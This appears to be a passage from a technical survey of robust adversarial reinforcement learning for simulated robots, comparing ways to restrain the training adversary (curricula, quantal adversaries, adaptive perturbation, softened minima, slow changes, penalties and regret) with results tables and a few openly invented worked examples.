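In tests on a simulated G1 humanoid, six of the 31 conditions were inside the training ranges, 18 were on the boundary and five were beyond it. The other two were the nominal flat and rough floors. Floor friction, for example, ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 in training and went down to 0.1 in testing. The two policies with the highest returns beyond the training ranges survived only about a quarter of the episodes when the robot's actions arrived late. A policy can therefore have a good average return outside the training ranges even if the robot often falls.

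Most tests in the common grid vary one factor at a time, which makes the methods look more robust than they are. A separate test on Hopper combined changes in friction, masses and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions. Under this combination, the strongest online method and the strongest method trained on fixed data both scored less than half of what they did in the nominal environment, and worse than under any single change.

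## Restraining the adversary

If training on a wide range lowers return too much under normal conditions, the designer can narrow the range. Several methods keep the range and restrict the adversary instead. The adversary may start weak and grow stronger, make mistakes, be penalized for large disturbances, or change the environment only slowly. The resulting policies often lose less return, but restraining the adversary also makes the agent's problem easier, as narrowing the range does.

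To find out whether restraint adds anything, the designer can train against an ordinary adversary on several ranges and test every policy twice, in the nominal environment and at its worst over the widest range. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Training | Nominal return | Worst-case return on the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversary, narrow range | 3,000 | 300 |
| Ordinary adversary, medium range | 2,600 | 900 |
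| Ordinary adversary, wide range | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Restrained adversary, wide range | 2,500 | 950 |

Compared with the ordinary adversary on the wide range, restraint gains 500 points of nominal return and loses 350 in the worst case. Using the medium range instead gains 600 and loses 400, a similar trade, so restraint has no clear advantage. It would be an improvement if its worst-case return were higher, for example 1,200.

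### Raising the strength on a schedule

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a weak adversary and raises its force limit. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, reimplemented it for a comparison with 200 training iterations. The limit is 0 for the first 40 iterations and equals the full force F after iteration 160. In between it rises in a straight line:

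limit at iteration k = F × (k − 40)/120

Because the schedule ends at full force, it doesn't change the value the critic should finally predict for a given policy. It can only help the agent find a better policy.

In practice, old data weaken the adversary's effect on the critic. In these experiments the agent collects five episodes of 500 steps per iteration, 500,000 steps in total, and the replay buffer holds a million, so it never discards a record. At the end of training the buffer contains as many records with no force as at full force, and the average limit is half of F. A critic that doesn't take the limit as an input will therefore predict a return between the nominal value and the value under full force.

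### Raising the adversary's competence

The method that Reddi and colleagues propose, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), leaves the force limit alone and makes the adversary gradually more rational. The adversary earns a bonus for acting randomly, and a temperature α sets the size of the bonus. In theory, it then chooses a push a with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, a)/α)

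where Q is the return the agent can expect after the push. Suppose one push leaves the robot with an expected return of 50 and another leaves it with 49.9. At α = 1 the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, at α = 0.05 it does so 88% of the time, and at α = 0.001 practically always.

The algorithm draws α from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero as training proceeds. Each shift must keep the agent's estimated return above a threshold and may change the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.5. When Reddi and colleagues varied the KL limit, a low value left the adversary too random at the end of training, and with a high one, its behavior changed faster than the agent could adapt.

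Reddi and colleagues describe the starting adversary as completely irrational, but their settings don't quite match this. The mean temperature starts at 0.05 and ends near 0.001. On tasks with rewards of up to 1 per step, an adversary at 0.05 is indifferent only between pushes with very similar effects. It can also push up to the full force limit from the start, so even its random pushes can be large.

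They tested the methods on 15 simulated control problems, with 10 seeds each. The table gives the change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. To measure performance, they froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. To measure robustness, they ran the policy without an adversary and changed masses, friction coefficients and similar settings.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
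|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL is the only method here that improves on SAC in both columns. Force Curriculum is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of the force range, because it applies QARL's automatic schedule to the force limit. The range starts near zero and widens as the agent learns to cope with the forces. Force Curriculum did worse on both measures than RARL, which has no schedule. CAT differs from RARL in its schedule and also in its adversary, which acts through the robot's own joints and finds each disturbance by gradient descent.

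So widening the range step by step did not reproduce QARL's result. But none of these methods used a fixed, smaller force limit, and Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose strong forces. A RARL agent trained with half the force might have lost less.

QARL's clearest success is a task that RARL failed to learn. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which the adversary could blow wind across part of the path. RARL settled on a poor policy, while the QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the other three. It still reached the goal in winds four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum sometimes succeeded too. In this task, the schedule made training succeed without making the agent less robust.

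Curricula have had mixed results against other kinds of attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used one for agents whose observations were falsified. Its Pong agent withstood perturbations of up to 25/255, compared with 5/255 for the best earlier method. In supervised learning, *Ignition Phase* (2025) found that a different method, also called CAT, often raised accuracy on undisturbed inputs but could lower robustness.

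The designer can also keep the temperature fixed and use it to reflect their beliefs about the world. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) sample several observations with the sensor noise they expect and favor the harmful ones with the same kind of exponential weight. At a high temperature, their adversary becomes ordinary sensor noise, whereas QARL's becomes random pushes.

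### Adjusting the strength during training

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, let training itself set the strength. Their method, A2P, mixes the agent's action a with the adversary's action ā:

executed action = (1 − ε)a + εā

If the agent chooses a torque of 0.5 and the adversary wants −1, the robot applies 0.35 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.2. At each step the algorithm compares the distance between the two actions with a running average of earlier distances. It raises ε if the current distance is smaller than the average and lowers ε if it is larger. This is how Liu and colleagues' formula works, but in their text they describe the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close.

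The rule takes almost no computation and needs no access to the simulator's settings. But it depends only on the distance between two actions, which doesn't indicate whether the robot is in danger. RACER's risk term, by contrast, weakens the adversary when the robot is close to falling.

Liu and colleagues motivated the method with an experiment on fixed adversary strengths. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, a weight of ε = 0.2 clearly lowered the return in the training environment, while a weight of 0.01 did not. When they changed the robots' masses, policies trained with the strong adversary did better on most tasks. However, they measured this relative to each policy's own return at the normal mass, which favors the strong adversary because a policy that has already lost return under normal conditions has less left to lose.

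The main test compared A2P with plain SAC and with a version of SAC with a fixed ε, on four simulated robots and 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P had the best results on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and Walker, and its learning curves stayed close to SAC's. It also beat a version that picked ε at random in each training epoch.

The paper doesn't state which fixed ε the baseline used. Liu and colleagues had trained policies with a series of fixed weights up to 0.2 but reported those policies' returns only in the training environment, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen constant would have matched A2P.

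One result in the A2P paper suggests that the adversary may matter little. The parameter β sets how slowly the running average changes. At β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero, so every distance is above average and ε should shrink until the adversary disappears. On Hopper, agents trained with this setting earned 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 under an attack on their observations. Agents trained with the best setting, β = 0.5, earned 3,043 and 2,621. The standard deviations ranged from about 480 to 810. If the code follows the formulas, training with almost no adversary did about as well as the full method on this test. However, the test attacked observations, while A2P trains against changed actions.

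### Softening the minimum

M2TD3 trains its actor only against the candidate ω with the lowest predicted value. Tanabe and colleagues suspected that this makes learning unstable, so they built a variant, SoftM2TD3, that trains against a weighted average of all five candidates. Each candidate's weight is how often it has recently had the lowest predicted value.

Suppose the critic predicts 900, 850, 800, 750 and 500 for the five candidates. M2TD3 trains the policy to raise the lowest value, 500. If the last candidate has a frequency of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, SoftM2TD3 trains the policy to raise the frequency-weighted average, 630. At the start of training all frequencies are equal, so SoftM2TD3 resembles domain randomization over five environments. If one candidate is nearly always the worst, SoftM2TD3 becomes nearly the same as M2TD3. Both methods use the same critic target, whereas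 ExpectRL builds caution into the critic's loss.

The extra computation is small, but the designer gives up a clear guarantee. The frequencies change during training, so nobody can state in advance how much weight the worst environment will have. The table gives mean returns over 10 training runs.

| Task | Worst-case return, M2TD3 | Worst-case return, SoftM2TD3 | Average return, M2TD3 | Average return, SoftM2TD3 |
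|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 4,080 | 4,510 | 4,780 |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 3,920 | 5,440 | 5,560 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | 70 | 2,660 | 2,980 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,240 | 3,890 | 4,000 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,820 | 4,350 | 4,520 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 1,530 | 3,790 | 4,020 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 598 | 2,680 | 2,670 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 579 | 2,510 | 2,260 |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 198 | 850 | 790 |
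| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 94,900 | 108,000 | 103,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 79,400 | 97,000 | 107,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 62,000 | 59,900 | 109,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 653 | 966 | 917 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 136 | 613 | 626 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 3,020 | 3,700 | 3,510 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,640 | 4,720 | 4,370 |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 4,270 | 4,210 |
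| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 6,000 | 6,040 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 2,960 | 2,440 |

SoftM2TD3 has a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on 9 of the 19 tasks and a higher average return on 9, though not the same 9. Only three of the differences exceed twice their standard error: M2TD3's worst-case lead on Hopper 3, and SoftM2TD3's average leads on Ant 2 and HalfCheetah 3.

Even where softening helped, it recovered little of the average return lost to caution. On HalfCheetah 1, it raised the average return by 110, but M2TD3 trails domain randomization there by 2,040. Tanabe and colleagues designed the variant for tasks like the two with short ranges, where domain randomization beats M2TD3 even in the worst case. On both, SoftM2TD3 had a lower worst-case return than M2TD3.

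### Slow changes

Another restriction concerns how fast the environment may change. The adversary may pick any ω in the range, but from one step to the next it can move ω by at most a distance L. With L = 0, ω stays fixed for the whole episode. If L is as large as the range, the adversary is the per-step adversary. For any L in between, the values come in this order:

fixed worst case ≥ worst case with slow changes ≥ per-step worst case

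A critic trained for slow changes should therefore predict higher values than a per-step critic, and the difference can be large. In the earlier two-state example, the per-step adversary held the return at 0 by switching a probability between two extremes at every step. If the probability can change by only 0.01 per step, each switch takes 100 steps and this strategy fails.

If L, the most ω can change in one step, is a thousandth of the width of its range, then ω can move by at most a tenth of that width in 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps account for 63% of the discounted value of a constant reward, so the critic's predictions should usually be close to the fixed worst case.

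*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) trained agents against such slow adversaries. It tested them in 1,000-step episodes, in which the parameters started at a random ω and then followed a preset schedule, such as a cosine curve or a steady drift to a corner of the range. Agents trained with the time limit outperformed all baselines in every environment and schedule. Only a version of the method that can read the true ω did better.

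That exception points to a drawback of the approach. When ω can change only at a limited rate, its next value depends on its current one, so two identical robot states can have different futures. An agent that cannot observe ω, such as a real robot with no direct measurement of the floor's friction, has to estimate it from recent experience or act without knowing it.

The tests also suit the method because their schedules change the environment smoothly, as training did, and don't react to the robot. They therefore can't measure the robot's return against the worst slow adversary.

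Narrowing the range of settings the adversary can choose is a poor substitute for limiting how fast it can change them. A narrower range excludes extreme settings, such as a nearly frictionless floor, while a speed limit excludes only sudden jumps between settings. With a speed limit, the agent loses no protection it needs if real conditions change slowly, but the robustness guarantee doesn't cover abrupt changes, such as a walking robot stepping from carpet onto ice.

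### Making the adversary pay

A semi-cooperative adversary receives the reward

αR_c − (1 − α)R_p

where R_p is the agent's reward and R_c is a reward for keeping the disturbance small. (This α is a mixing weight, not a temperature.) At α = 0 the game is strictly competitive. At α = 0.2, one unit of R_c is worth a quarter of a unit of damage, and at α = 0.5 the two count equally. The adversary therefore saves large disturbances for moments when they do enough harm to justify their price, much as in Morimoto and Doya's early method, where the disturber paid for the square of its push.

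Schott and colleagues used this reward in their highway task when they raised the distance for fictitious self-play from 1,600 m to 2,000 m. They tried values of α from 0 to 0.5, and 0.2 worked best.

This experiment compares restraint with a smaller limit, at least indirectly. The 1,600 m figure is for the strictly competitive adversary at its best radius. Shrinking the radius further made the agent worse, while penalizing disturbances made it better. A penalty still lets the adversary use a large disturbance occasionally, which a smaller radius forbids.

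The 400 m gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Schott and colleagues chose α using the same dense-traffic scores they report. Each value of α also requires training a new adversary and a new agent. Switching to a different adversary, EACN, helped more than restraining the existing one.

The critical attacker in Zhang and colleagues' humanoid study is also penalized, in this case for each attack. Because the researchers measured each policy's robustness at its own training level, their results can't show whether a persistent attacker with smaller limits would have given the same combination of nominal return and robustness.

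### Minimizing regret

The last approach changes what the adversary is looking for. The regret of a policy π in an environment ω is the return it misses compared with the best policy for that environment:

regret(π, ω) = [highest return any policy gets in ω] − J(π, ω)

The adversary looks for the ω with the largest regret, and the agent tries to make that regret small. The two objectives can prefer different policies, as in this invented example:

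| | Slippery floor | Normal floor | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 100 | 1,000 | | |
| Policy A | 90 | 500 | 90 | 500 |
| Policy B | 60 | 950 | 60 | 50 |

The max-min objective selects policy A, which earns 30 more than policy B on the slippery floor and 450 less on the normal one. Minimizing regret selects policy B, whose return is never more than 50 below the best possible. This guarantee is relative, and policy B's lowest return, 60, is less than policy A's, so a designer who needs at least 80 everywhere can't use policy B.

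Regret also discourages the adversary from choosing unsolvable environments. If no policy can walk with a certain combination of masses, every policy has zero regret there, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. A max-min adversary would choose that environment repeatedly. Narrowing the range could also exclude it, but only if the designer knew in advance where it was. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* similarly regularizes the adversary to keep environments challenging yet solvable, and reports more stable training and better robustness in robot control and highway merging.

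The main difficulty is finding the best possible return in each environment. With a handful of environments, the designer can train a specialist for each one, as in the fixed-grid test. With a continuous range, an algorithm has to estimate the best return, for example by training a second agent in the same environments and measuring regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. If the second agent is also weak in some environment, the measured regret is too small and the adversary overlooks that environment. If the second agent was just lucky, the measured regret is too large, and an adversary that searches for large regrets will tend to find such cases.

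Tanabe and colleagues mention regret-based methods as a way to avoid too much caution, but did not include one among their baselines. A good first test would be the worst case on Ant 3, where M2TD3 earned 100 and domain randomization −320. If a specialist trained in the worst of the Ant 3 environments can't walk either, a regret adversary would not select those environments, and the agent could train where it can learn something. If the specialist can walk, the regret is large, and the adversary would send the agent there just as a max-min adversary does.
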